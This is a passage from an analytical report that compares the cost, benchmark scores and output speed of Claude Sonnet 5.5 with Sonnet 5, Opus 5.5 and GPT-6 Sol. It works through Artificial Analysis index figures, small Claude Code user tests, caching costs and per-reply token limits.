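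| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reason over long texts |

Artificial Analysis made most of its changes to the summer's index within a few days. On 4 September, it added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become too easy for leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also put 40% of the weight on tests with private questions or answers, which AI companies can't tune their models to. Three days later, it moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and replaced another test with AutomationBench-AA, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Sonnet 5 at max effort cost $1.53 per task on the July index and $5.09 on version 4.3.2, at the same token prices.

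Cost and output tokens per task also depend on how they are averaged. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, it divided the total cost of running the index, and the total output tokens, by the number of tasks. It now describes both figures as weighted averages. In June it also began counting cached input separately, so the cost reflects the lower price of text the model rereads.

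Sonnet 5's results confirm that these are no longer simple averages. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists totals of $6,998 and 367 million output tokens for the whole test run at max effort, and averages of $5.09 and 118,000 tokens per task. If these were simple averages, dividing each total by its average would give the same number of tasks, but the cost figures give 1,375 and the token figures give 3,110.

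Weighting can greatly change the average cost per task. Version 5 of the index came out in October. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions in that version and AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks, but each test counts for 15% of the score. If each AA-Omniscience question cost 1 cent and each AA-Briefcase task cost $20, the simple average over all 3,091 would be about 60 cents, while weighting the two tests equally would give about $10.

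The weighted cost of $7.60 is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary request, even at max effort. Some of the tests are single questions, so the long jobs in the index must cost considerably more than $7.60 each.

### Results at max effort

Sonnet 5.5 scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, placing second overall, two points behind Opus 5.5 and 18 ahead of Sonnet 5. It also used the most output tokens per task that the company had seen. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the post in which Artificial Analysis announced the score.

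The last three rows of this table split each model's cost by multiplying its output tokens by the output price.

| At max effort | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 56 | 38 | 58 |
| Output tokens per task | 193,000 | 118,000 | about 120,000 |
| Cost per task | $7.60 | $5.09 | $5.98 |
| Cost of output | $1.93 | $1.18 | $2.40 |
| Cost of input and caching | $5.67 | $3.91 | $3.58 |
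| Output as a share of cost | 25% | 23% | 40% |

At max effort, Sonnet 5.5 cost 27% more per task than Opus 5.5 and scored slightly lower, even though most of its token prices were half as high. Developers who want the best result on this kind of work have little reason to choose it over Opus 5.5.

The record applies only to max effort on this set of tests, so it doesn't support 24/7 Wall St.'s conclusion that "every call to the model consumes more tokens". A developer who sends Sonnet 5.5 a short question at medium effort could easily use fewer tokens than before.

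### Where the $7.60 goes

At $10 per million, the record 193,000 output tokens cost $1.93, only a quarter of the bill. The other $5.67 must have gone on text the model read, either for the first time or again on later turns.

This calculation assumes that Artificial Analysis weights tokens and costs in the same way, which it probably does, since it describes both as weighted averages per index task. If the weights differ, the split could be quite different. Across Sonnet 5's whole test run, unweighted, output made up 52% of the bill (367 million tokens at $10 per million, out of $6,998), compared with 23% of the weighted cost. Weighting that favours long jobs would be expected to produce a gap in that direction, because rereading takes up more of the bill as the number of turns grows.

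Sonnet 5.5 cost $2.51 more per task than Sonnet 5. About 75 cents of the increase came from more output tokens and $1.76 from more input tokens. With the same number of output tokens as Sonnet 5, it would still have cost about a third more per task.

The comparison with Opus 5.5 also suggests that Sonnet 5.5 read a lot of text. Opus 5.5 cost twice as much for new input and the same for cache reads, but its input and caching cost $2.09 less per task. If the two models had a similar mix of new and cached text, Sonnet 5.5 read between 1.6 and 3.2 times as much as Opus 5.5. The lower figure applies if nearly all the cost came from cache reads, and the higher if nearly all came from new text.

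The example task from earlier, which starts with 20,000 tokens and grows by 3,000 on each turn, would take about 120 turns to reach an input cost of $5.67 with caching. Rereading would account for $4.69 of that. Real benchmark tasks vary far more, but a bill that large is hard to reach without a very long run or a very large amount of material.

Anthropic's 7 October price cut, which halved the price of cache reads, should help because so much of the cost probably comes from rereading. If cache reads cost $4.69 per task, the cut would lower the bill from $7.60 to about $5.26. If it saves 20%, which Anthropic says is the saving on most agentic work, the bill would be $6.08. Both are still above Sonnet 5's $5.09. For Sonnet 5.5 to become cheaper than Sonnet 5 at max effort, cache reads would have to make up nearly 90% of its spending on input and caching.

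### Lower effort settings

Few developers need max effort for everyday work, so the lower settings matter more for Anthropic's claim. Artificial Analysis ran Sonnet 5 at all five effort levels on version 4.3.2. The last column shows what Sonnet 5.5 would have to cost to be 30% cheaper at the same level.

| Effort | Sonnet 5: score | Output tokens per task | Of which reasoning | Cost per task | 30% less |
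|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 15,000 | 7,000 | $0.51 | $0.36 |
| Medium | 28 | 27,000 | 15,000 | $1.00 | $0.70 |
| High | 32 | 44,000 | 28,000 | $1.79 | $1.25 |
| Xhigh | 34 | 65,000 | 44,000 | $2.87 | $2.01 |
| Max | 38 | 118,000 | 88,000 | $5.09 | $3.56 |

Max effort is poor value on Sonnet 5. Moving from low to medium adds 4 points for 49 cents, while the same gain from xhigh to max costs $2.22. From low to max, reasoning grows from about half of the output to three-quarters, and the rest of the output roughly quadruples.

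Sonnet 5.5 costs $7.60 per task at max effort, more than twice the $3.56 that a 30% saving would require. At low effort, its score is better supported by evidence than its cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that the model's score on version 4.3 of the index rose by 20 points from low to max effort, which implies a score of about 36 at low. Sonnet 5 scored lower than that even at xhigh, its second-highest setting.

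| Sonnet 5.5 on version 4.3 | Score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 36 | | |
| Max | 56 | 193,000 | $7.60 |

Sonnet 5 cost ten times as much at max effort as at low, and so did Opus 5.5 on version 5 of the index. If the same ratio holds for Sonnet 5.5, its missing cost at low effort is roughly 76 cents per task. That would be 49% more than Sonnet 5 at low effort, but 74% less than Sonnet 5 at xhigh, which scored two points lower.

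The estimate of 76 cents could be well off, especially because Anthropic recalibrated the effort levels. Even so, it is fairly safe to say that Sonnet 5.5 costs less than Sonnet 5 for the same score. Sonnet 5.5 at low effort would cost at least 30% less than Sonnet 5 at xhigh if it stayed below $2.01, and it would stay below that if max effort cost at least four times as much as low effort.

A saving at the same effort level is much less certain. To cost 30% less than Sonnet 5 at low effort, Sonnet 5.5 would have to cost 36 cents per task, which would make max effort 21 times as expensive as low. That ratio is possible if the new model stops early on easy work and keeps going on hard work, but it is about double the ratio for the other two models.

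If these estimates are roughly right, a developer who switches from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 at the same effort setting could pay more for difficult work. If she also lowered the effort from xhigh to low, she could save a lot and would get results of about the same quality. Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 5.5 beat its predecessor's best scores at about a tenth of the cost refers to this kind of switch. On this index, Sonnet 5.5 at low effort scores about 2 points below Sonnet 5's best score of 38, at an estimated 15% of the cost.

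### What a solved task costs

Cost per task leaves out how often a model succeeds, which can reverse the comparison.

Artificial Analysis measured a success rate of about 64% for Sonnet 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, lower than the 70.6% that Anthropic reports. The test has only 66 tasks, so the gap is about four tasks, and differences in how the two companies ran the test could easily explain it. By late October, no model had scored above 67% on the test in Artificial Analysis' runs.

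The table below shows the average cost of an index task divided by the success rate on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This figure is only an illustration, because a Terminal-Bench attempt may cost more or less than the average index task.

| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, Anthropic's rate | $5.09 | 10.3% | $49.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's rate | $7.60 | 70.6% | $10.76 |
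| Sonnet 5.5, Artificial Analysis' rate | $7.60 | 64% | $11.88 |
| Opus 5.5, Anthropic's rate | $5.98 | 66.4% | $9.01 |

Sonnet 5.5 costs about 50% more per attempt than Sonnet 5 but 76% to 78% less per solved task. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact prices, because even at the lower success rate, an attempt on Sonnet 5.5 would have to cost six times as much as one on Sonnet 5 for the cost per solved task to be equal.

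The Terminal-Bench comparison is extreme because Sonnet 5 does so badly on it that few people would use that model for such work. At these prices, Sonnet 5.5 at max effort costs less per solved task only if its success rate is at least 1.5 times Sonnet 5's. That is impossible if Sonnet 5 already succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, so paying for max effort on Sonnet 5.5 would be a waste for routine jobs.

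Dividing $7.60 by the index score of 56 would not give a cost per solved task, because the index combines success rates with other measures, including Elo ratings, which rank models by comparing their work in pairs.

Failures also take developers time to check and repair. If that time costs $10 per failure, the extra $2.51 for an attempt on Sonnet 5.5 pays for itself once the model succeeds 25 percentage points more often than Sonnet 5. On Terminal-Bench, it succeeds at least 50 points more often.

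### GPT-6 Sol at the same token prices

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6 Sol to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on 22 September, matching the prices of Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released six days later. But Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Sol cost $1.06 per task, about a seventh as much as Sonnet 5.5 at max effort.

GPT-6 Sol's $1.06 per task would have paid for only 106,000 output tokens even if input had been free, so it wrote at most 55% as many per task as Sonnet 5.5. If output made up a quarter of its cost, as it did for Sonnet 5.5, it wrote about 27,000 per task.

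The two companies use different tokenizers, so their token counts are not strictly comparable. The tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Sonnet 5 produces about 30% more tokens than its predecessor for the same text, but a difference of that size would explain only a small part of a sevenfold gap in cost. Most of the gap must come from how much the models read and write.

At these costs, Sonnet 5.5 at max effort could be cheaper per solved task only on tasks where GPT-6 Sol succeeds less than 14% of the time. It could still be worth the money where mistakes are expensive. With the same $10 cost per failure, Sonnet 5.5 would have to succeed 65 percentage points more often to recoup the extra $6.54 per attempt, which is unlikely except on tasks that GPT-6 Sol can hardly do.

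At low effort, Sonnet 5.5 would cost an estimated 76 cents per task, less than GPT-6 Sol's $1.06, but it would score 20 points below its own best.

### Version 5 and later results

Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 5 on 27 October. The new version drops GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, updates several other tests and adds FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 coding tasks in real open-source projects, and its grading is meant to assess whether each project's maintainers would accept the model's change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks. The two new tests and AA-Briefcase each count for 15% of the score.

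Artificial Analysis reported Sonnet 5.5's results on two of these benchmarks, both at max effort, and the model did well on each. It came first on AA-Briefcase, with an Elo rating of 1,812. On FrontierCode 2.0 it scored 42%, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and four points behind Opus 5.5. The AA-Briefcase result supports Anthropic's description of Sonnet 5.5 as a strong model for documents and spreadsheets, and a developer could reasonably prefer it to Opus 5.5 for that work on quality alone.

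The top three models on the whole index at launch were Opus 5.5 with 58, GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Sonnet 5.5 had been two points behind Opus 5.5 on the index's previous version, but on version 5 it was at least three behind. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day later.

On the new index, Sonnet 5.5's score rises by 29 points from low to max effort, compared with 20 on version 4.3. Since it scored no more than 55 at max effort, it scored at most about 26 at low effort. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, at 98 cents per task, so Sonnet 5.5 would need to be much cheaper than that to be the better choice. Sonnet 5.5 at low effort may therefore not be the bargain on harder work that it appeared to be on version 4.3.

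The cost of Opus 5.5 at max effort also rose 68%, from $5.98 to $10.04 per task. The same increase would take Sonnet 5.5 from $7.60 to about $12.80, or about $10.20 if the cut in cache-read prices saves 20%. GPT-6.1 Sol, the successor to GPT-6 Sol, cost $1.27 per task and scored at least as high as Sonnet 5.5.

Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into separate indexes for six fields. Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, the company's German home page, gave these scores at max effort in early November:

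| Field | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 56 | 59 | 56 |
| Strategy and operations | 58 | 61 | 58 |
| Law | 52 | 58 | 54 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 54 | 58 | 52 |
| Engineering | 58 | 65 | 59 |
| Economics | 54 | 60 | 56 |

Sonnet 5.5 trails Opus 5.5 least in finance and strategy, by 3 points each, and most in engineering, by 7. It beats GPT-6.1 Sol by 2 points in healthcare, which a hospital might find worth paying for. In strategy, both scores round to 58, but Artificial Analysis ranks Sonnet 5.5 higher. GPT-6.1 Sol ranks higher in the other four fields, probably at a much lower cost.

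## Small tests by users in Claude Code and the API

Most everyday jobs are much smaller than the tasks in the Intelligence Index. Some users have tested Sonnet 5.5 on work that costs a few cents per attempt. In the most careful of these tests, suwa_nobu compared five Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 30 September. On a job with many steps, Sonnet 5.5 cost 31% less than Sonnet 5 on average, almost exactly the maximum saving Anthropic had announced two days earlier. On a job with very few steps, it cost 16% less but usually took longer.

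### Adding up orders

In the longer job, the model gets a folder of five files, each listing users and amounts, and a separate file of blocked users. It must add up the amounts for everyone who isn't blocked and write the total, 4,500, to a new file. In the shorter job, it must count the lines containing the word ERROR in a 20-line log and write down the number, 7.

suwa_nobu ran each of the five models five times on the orders and three times on the log, 40 runs in all. Every run used a new project folder and new settings, so that nothing carried over from the one before. All 40 runs produced the right number, and Claude Code never switched to a different model. The whole test cost $4.33. The commands set no effort level, so each model presumably ran at its default, which for Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code is medium.

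These are the results for the orders:

| Model | Turns (median) | API time (median) | Cost (median) | Cost (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 10.0 s | $0.0696 | $0.0793 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10 | 16.0 s | $0.1108 | $0.1142 |
| Opus 5.5 | 11 | 19.8 s | $0.1457 | $0.1432 |
| Opus 5 | 10 | 22.7 s | $0.2168 | $0.2270 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 14.2 s | $0.0424 | $0.0413 |

Sonnet 5.5's median cost was 37% lower than Sonnet 5's, and its mean cost was 31% lower. The mean is the better guide to a bill because customers pay for slow runs as well as typical ones. Mean output fell by only 17%.

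Every run succeeded, so the cost per solved task is the same as the cost per task. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model from 2025, was the cheapest, at about half the cost of Sonnet 5.5. A developer whose tasks are this easy could save more by switching to a smaller model than to a newer Sonnet.

Sonnet 5.5 took 5, 8, 5, 5 and 12 turns, while Sonnet 5 took 12, 10, 10, 9 and 13, so the mean fell by 35%. Listing the folder, opening the six files one at a time, writing the answer and reporting back takes nine turns, which was Sonnet 5's minimum. Sonnet 5.5 finished in five turns three times, so it probably read several files at once. That matches what early testers said about grouped tool calls. suwa_nobu also quotes Anthropic's launch material about "a third fewer tool calls and roughly half the shell runs".

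Sonnet 5.5's five runs had a published median of 6.96 cents, a maximum of 9.64 and a mean of 7.93, so three of them must have cost between 6.4 and 7.0 cents and the other two between 9.1 and 9.6. The three cheaper runs were about 40% below Sonnet 5's mean and the other two were 16% to 20% below it, so no single run saved close to 31%.

If the three cheap runs were the ones with five turns, each extra turn cost about half a cent, the same as 500 output tokens (several paragraphs of text).

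### Counting errors in a log

The log takes only two or three turns, so there are few to save. The table shows the medians of three runs, and the last two rows split each bill using the output price of $10 per million tokens.

| | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in each run | 3, 3, 3 | 10, 2, 2 |
| API time | 5.8 s | 4.6 s |
| Output tokens | 493 | 169 |
| Cost | $0.0527 | $0.0631 |
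| Cost of output | 0.49¢ | 0.17¢ |
| Cost of input and caching | 4.78¢ | 6.14¢ |

Sonnet 5.5 wrote almost three times as much as Sonnet 5, but its 493 output tokens cost only half a cent, or 9% of the bill. Writing as little as Sonnet 5 did would have saved a third of a cent.

The other 4.78 cents paid for text the model read. A 20-line log is only a few hundred tokens, so nearly all of that text must have been Claude Code's instructions and descriptions of the available tools, which it sends with every job. On a short job, this fixed cost can easily exceed the cost of the work.

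The cost of a run depends on whether its input text is already in the cache. In an earlier test of Opus 5.5, described in *Claude Opus 5.5 の「40%安い」は、キャッシュの当たり方で24%にも59%にもなった*, suwa_nobu asked the model to count the functions in a Python file, which took 93 output tokens. The first run stored about 60,000 tokens in the cache, read about 80,000 from it and cost 49.5 cents. Later runs read about 140,000 tokens from the cache, stored none and cost 3.0 cents each. The output cost a fifth of a cent every time, so the difference came from caching.

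Those figures also suggest that Claude Code stored text at the one-hour price. For Opus 5.5 that price is $8 per million tokens, so storing 60,000 tokens costs 48 cents. Adding 1.6 cents for rereading gives 49.6 cents, almost exactly the amount billed. At the five-minute price, the run would have cost about 32 cents. For Sonnet 5.5, storing a token for an hour costs 20 times what rereading one cost at launch.

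The test of Sonnet 5.5 used new settings for every run, so each run probably incurred most of this starting cost again. A developer who gives Claude Code several jobs in one session pays it once, as long as the cache doesn't expire. The average cost per job should therefore be lower than in this test, and turns should account for a larger share of it.

### Where the log saving came from

suwa_nobu traces the 16% saving on the log to caching, because Claude Code stored less text for Sonnet 5.5. The gap in input and caching costs is 1.36 cents, equivalent to storing about 3,400 tokens for an hour. Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same tokenizer, so the same text should have produced the same number of tokens.

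Claude Code may send the two models different instructions, or more of Sonnet 5.5's instructions may still have been in Anthropic's cache from an earlier run. New settings on the user's computer would not necessarily prevent that caching. In either case, the saving would not come from Sonnet 5.5 doing the job more efficiently.

The same gap could have affected the orders. If so, it would account for 1.4 of the 3.5 cents that Sonnet 5.5 saved there, leaving a saving of about 20%. suwa_nobu attributes the whole 31% saving to fewer steps, which probably overstates their effect, though they would still explain most of it.

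The finding that Sonnet 5.5 was slower on the log is also uncertain, because it rests on median times. Sonnet 5.5 took three turns in every run, while Sonnet 5 took two turns in two runs and ten in the third. The median doesn't reflect how long that ten-turn run took. If it took more than about 9 seconds, Sonnet 5 was slower on average. It very likely did, since Sonnet 5's runs on the orders took 9 to 13 turns and none finished in under 11.4 seconds.

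### How much five runs can show

On the orders, Sonnet 5.5's most expensive run cost $0.0964, just under the $0.0965 of Sonnet 5's cheapest. suwa_nobu rightly concludes that nobody can count on the next run being 30% cheaper, only on saving that much on average over dozens of runs. The saving ranges from 0.1% to at least 45%, depending on which two runs one compares.

The near-tie does little to weaken the evidence that Sonnet 5.5 is cheaper on average for this job. If the two models had the same range of costs, Sonnet 5.5 would have all five of the cheapest runs by chance in only one test out of 252. If the two nearly equal runs had come out in the opposite order, the chance of a result at least that favourable to Sonnet 5.5 would still be only one in 126.

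The size of the saving is much less certain. A 95% confidence interval for the average saving runs from roughly 10% to 45%, based on the spread of costs implied by the published figures. The test is therefore consistent with Anthropic's figure, but also with a typical saving of 15%.

suwa_nobu notes that stopping after three runs would have given a mean saving of 29% and a median saving of 39%, close to the final 31% and 37%. This makes the result look more stable than it is, because the five runs include the first three. Five new runs could easily give a quite different answer. About 40 runs of each model would narrow the interval to around 5 percentage points either side, at a total cost of about $8.

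Results can also change from one day to the next. Two days before the 30 September test, suwa_nobu's *Claude Code で選べる12モデルに同じ仕事をさせた。1年で速度は2.7倍、値段は1%しか変わらなかった* gave twelve Claude models what appears to be the same log job, three times each. Sonnet 5 had a median cost of 8.03 cents and took 5.5 seconds. In the later test it cost 6.31 cents and took 4.6 seconds.

| Log job, median of three runs | Cost | Saving with Sonnet 5.5 at 5.27¢ |
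|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 on 28 September | 8.03¢ | 34% |
| Sonnet 5 on 30 September | 6.31¢ | 16% |

The cost of the same model on the same kind of job fell by 21% in two days, more than the difference between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. The drop may be due to chance or to a change in Claude Code, which had gone from version 2.1.283 to 2.1.285. Either way, a test this small can't establish a 16% saving. A developer who compares last week's bill for Sonnet 5 with this week's for Sonnet 5.5 could also credit the new model with a saving that has another cause.

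The earlier test guarded against such changes by running all twelve models once in each of three successive rounds, so a slow hour or a software update would have affected every model about equally.

Results from one job also don't show how the models compare on other jobs, however many times a tester repeats it. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) describes a broader design for comparing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5, with five runs per model in each of 15 scenarios, or 150 runs in total. No user seems to have done the same for Sonnet 5.5. suwa_nobu's two jobs can show that the saving differs between them, but not that the number of steps is the reason, because the jobs differ in other ways too.

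### A drawing that ran out of tokens

The length of the answer hardly affected the bill in either Claude Code job, but it greatly affected the bill when Willison sent his pelican request directly to Sonnet 5.5 through the API. That request failed at max effort for $1.28 and succeeded at xhigh for 5.74 cents.

*Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war* (Willison, 2026) explains the cause of such failures. Reasoning counts towards the limit of 128,000 tokens per reply, and the model reasons before it writes the drawing. If it is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, the reply ends without a drawing, but Anthropic still charges for every token. At xhigh, the reasoning and the drawing together can't have taken more than about 5,700 tokens.

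Willison had tried Opus 5.5 twice at max effort, and both attempts failed in this way. Each took nearly 20 minutes and cost $2.56. The summaries of its reasoning show it checking the length of the pelican's shin, plotting the position of a foot on a pedal, deciding to keep a fish in the basket and inspecting the teeth on the chainring. It seems to have had a workable plan long before it ran out of tokens, but it kept checking more details.

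He suspected that max effort was "effectively useless" on Opus 5.5, because a model that overthinks a silly drawing might also overthink serious work. The same claim would be an overstatement for Sonnet 5.5, which came second on the Intelligence Index at max effort and scored 20 points lower at low effort. Fable 5.1, a larger Anthropic model, also drew well at max effort, producing the best pelican he had seen from the company.

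Even so, the failure may be common on this kind of request. One failure in one attempt is consistent with a true failure rate of only 5%. If Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are equally prone to it, three failures in three attempts suggest a rate of at least 37% for this prompt at max effort. These results are little guide to other prompts or to the lower effort levels at which Willison got his drawings.

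The limit applies to each reply, not to a whole task, which is how Sonnet 5.5 could average 193,000 output tokens per task on the index. An agent that works in many turns can spread its reasoning over many replies, but a request for a drawing gets only one. Developers can reduce the cost of a failed reply by setting a lower maximum for each reply. With a cap of 20,000 tokens, the failed drawing would have cost 20 cents, and the successful one would still have finished well under the cap.

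### Fronset's comparison with Opus 5.5

Fronset's *When Claude Opus 5.5 Earns Its Price Over Claude Sonnet 5.5* compares the two models on three writing and judging tasks, using benchmark results from 31 October. It does not give the effort level or the number of runs, and Fronset sells a service that chooses between AI models for its customers. The results therefore deserve less weight than suwa_nobu's, even though Fronset reports error margins.

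| Task | Sonnet 5.5: score out of 10 | Cost | Opus 5.5: score out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a claim stays consistent | 8.69 ± 0.26 | $0.03 | 8.60 ± 0.24 | $0.36 |
| Writing prompts for images | 8.80 ± 0.14 | $0.01 | 8.93 ± 0.14 | $0.03 |
| Writing prompts for sections of text | 8.17 ± 0.46 | $0.05 | 9.11 ± 0.22 | $0.10 |

The scores are too close to separate the models on claims and image prompts, where Sonnet 5.5 is much cheaper. On section prompts, Opus 5.5 is clearly better but costs twice as much.

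The twelvefold cost gap on claims is suspicious, because Opus 5.5's token prices are at most double Sonnet 5.5's. Fronset reports that only 19% of its Opus 5.5 calls on that task returned an answer, and gives no such rate for Sonnet 5.5. If the $0.36 includes failed calls, they would make each answer about five times as expensive, which together with the doubled token price would explain most of the gap. A developer whose Opus 5.5 calls nearly always succeed could then expect Sonnet 5.5 to save them closer to half than eleven-twelfths.

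## Whether it is 30% faster

Anthropic says Sonnet 5.5 writes at least 30% faster than Sonnet 5. Outside evidence fits that claim but consists only of one timed request and an undated speed for Sonnet 5. On hard tasks at max effort, Sonnet 5.5 probably still takes longer to finish because it writes so much more.

### What the claim covers

Anthropic's claim is about output speed. The company also calls Sonnet 5.5 "our fastest Sonnet model to date". A model with a 30% higher output speed writes the same text in 23% less time, because 1 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.77. To save 30% of the time, it would have to write 43% faster.

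Anthropic made the claim without giving a speed in tokens per second, the effort level and platform it used for the measurement, or the cause of the gain. In its documentation, Anthropic rates the latency of Sonnet 5.5 as "Fast", between "Moderate" for Opus 5.5 and "Fastest" for the small Haiku 4.5, but it doesn't define these labels in seconds.

Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 share a tokenizer, so 30% more tokens per second means 30% more text per second. The claim "fastest Sonnet model to date" is less clear, because Sonnet 4.6 fits more text into each token. Sonnet 5.5 at 130 tokens per second would produce about as much text as Sonnet 4.6 at 100.

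Output speed excludes the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and receiving the start of the reply. The model reads the prompt during this wait. The research group Epoch AI measured how the wait grows with prompt length for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and two OpenAI models. The wait grew at an increasing rate for the OpenAI models but followed a very different pattern for the Claude models.

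Models that generate text quickly don't necessarily start quickly. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, a ranking from before Sonnet 5.5's release, none of the four models that generated text fastest was among the four quickest to start. The fastest, Mercury 2, generated 939 tokens per second.

A reasoning model's first token is usually part of its reasoning, so the user waits longer for the first word of the answer. If the model reasons for 1,300 tokens at 130 tokens per second, the answer starts ten seconds later than it would without reasoning. A higher output speed shortens that delay, but not the time the model takes to read the prompt.

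### Evidence on output speed

Artificial Analysis lists what appears to be an output speed of 102 tokens per second for Sonnet 5 at max effort. Another of its listings gives 101, and neither is dated. If 102 is right, Sonnet 5.5 has to reach about 133 tokens per second to be 30% faster, as Anthropic claims.

No independent tester seems to have published the same measurement for Sonnet 5.5. Speed figures can come later than scores. Artificial Analysis, for example, first listed Opus 5.5 at max effort with a score and a cost but no speed.

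Willison's successful pelican drawing allows a rough estimate of the model's speed. The drawing took 41 seconds at xhigh effort and cost 5.74 cents, almost all of it for about 5,740 output tokens. That works out to about 140 tokens per second.

That is 37% faster than Sonnet 5's 102 tokens per second. The true output speed was probably a little higher than 140, because the 41 seconds include the wait for the first token. If that wait was two seconds, the model wrote at 147 tokens per second.

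A single request is weak evidence, though, because an online service's speed can vary between requests, for instance with how many people are using it. Suppose requests run up to 20% faster or slower than the model's typical speed. A request that ran at 140 tokens per second could then come from a model that typically runs at anywhere from 117 to 175 tokens per second, or 14% to 72% faster than Sonnet 5.

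The two speeds also come from different testers and probably different dates. The prompts may have differed too, since Artificial Analysis measured Sonnet 4.6 with prompts of 10,000 tokens, far longer than a request for a drawing. The difference in effort, xhigh for one model and max for the other, probably matters less, because effort mainly changes how much a model writes.

A developer could check the claim for about $2 by sending each model the same 100 requests for 1,000-token answers, alternating between the models. She would divide the number of tokens in each answer by the time between the first token and the last. Reasoning before the answer would need to be off on both models, or the API may hide some of the text being timed. If the standard deviation of speed between requests is 20%, a measured gain of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 37%.

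### Differences between platforms

Developers can use Sonnet 5.5 through Anthropic's API or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No one seems to have published a comparison of its speed on these platforms, so it is unclear whether all of them offer the 30% gain. Comparing it with Sonnet 5 across providers would be easiest at max effort, where Artificial Analysis lists four providers for Sonnet 5. At high effort, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) Benchmarks y análisis* lists only Anthropic.

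Results for older Claude models suggest that the platforms differ more in how soon an answer starts than in how fast the model writes it. For Opus 4.5, Artificial Analysis reports these figures:

| Provider | Output speed (tokens per second) | Time to first answer token | Time to finish a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 46.3 | 11.85 s | 22.6 s |
| Microsoft Azure | 45.0 | 9.42 s | 20.5 s |

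The last column adds the wait to the time needed to write 500 tokens. Amazon's output speed was 3% higher than Azure's, but a 500-token answer would arrive about two seconds later from Amazon. Amazon would finish first only on answers longer than about 3,900 tokens. Anthropic's API had the shortest wait, at 7.50 seconds, although it wasn't among the three fastest providers by output speed.

The gaps were much smaller for Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning. Artificial Analysis measured a time to first token of 0.85 seconds on Google, 0.98 on Anthropic's API and 1.10 on Amazon. The quarter-second difference between Google and Amazon hardly matters for one reply, but it adds up to 25 seconds over an agent's 100 turns.

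### How long a task takes

For a single reply, the total time is roughly:

time ≈ waiting time + output tokens ÷ output speed

Artificial Analysis calculates end-to-end response time in much the same way, by adding the time to first token, the time a model spends thinking and the time it takes to write 500 tokens.

The table below compares an older model with a newer one that writes 30% faster. The older model writes 6,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, and both models take two seconds to start.

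| | Output tokens | Speed | Writing time | Total with wait | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 6,000 | 100 | 60.0 s | 62.0 s | |
| Newer model, 20% fewer tokens | 4,800 | 130 | 36.9 s | 38.9 s | −37% |
| Newer model, 60% more tokens | 9,600 | 130 | 73.8 s | 75.8 s | +22% |

If the newer model produces 20% fewer tokens, it takes 38% less time to write them (0.8 ÷ 1.3 = 0.62). If it produces 60% more, it takes 23% longer (1.6 ÷ 1.3 = 1.23). The two models take equally long to write when the newer one produces exactly 30% more tokens.

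The 60% case matches the increase that *Anthropic再推Claude 5.5* (李) reports at max effort on the Intelligence Index. At 102 tokens per second, Sonnet 5 would need about 19 minutes to write its average of 118,000 tokens. At 133 tokens per second, Sonnet 5.5 would need about 24 minutes to write its average of 193,000. To finish as soon as Sonnet 5, it would have to write at about 167 tokens per second, 64% faster than Sonnet 5.

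A higher output speed saves a smaller share of the total time on very short replies, because it doesn't shorten the wait before the first token. If a model takes one second to start and one second to write 100 tokens, a 30% higher output speed cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1.77, a saving of 12%.

An agent waits for the model on every turn and for each tool call. The table shows how much these waits matter in the earlier ten-turn example, where the model writes 500 tokens per turn and makes nine tool calls. It assumes a one-second wait on each turn and two seconds for each tool call.

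| | Turns | Waiting | Tools | Writing | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second | 10 | 10 s | 18 s | 50.0 s | 78.0 s | |
| 130 tokens per second | 10 | 10 s | 18 s | 38.5 s | 66.5 s | 15% |
| 100 tokens per second, fewer turns | 7 | 7 s | 12 s | 35.0 s | 54.0 s | 31% |
| 130 tokens per second, fewer turns | 7 | 7 s | 12 s | 26.9 s | 45.9 s | 41% |

In this example, taking three fewer turns saves twice as much time as writing 30% faster. The reduction in turns roughly matches 雷峰网's *深度拆解 Sonnet 5.5*, which reports that the model makes around 30% fewer tool calls. Fewer turns would matter more for a developer with slow tools. If each tool call ran a test suite for a minute, the higher output speed would save only 2% of the total time, while the three fewer turns would save a third.

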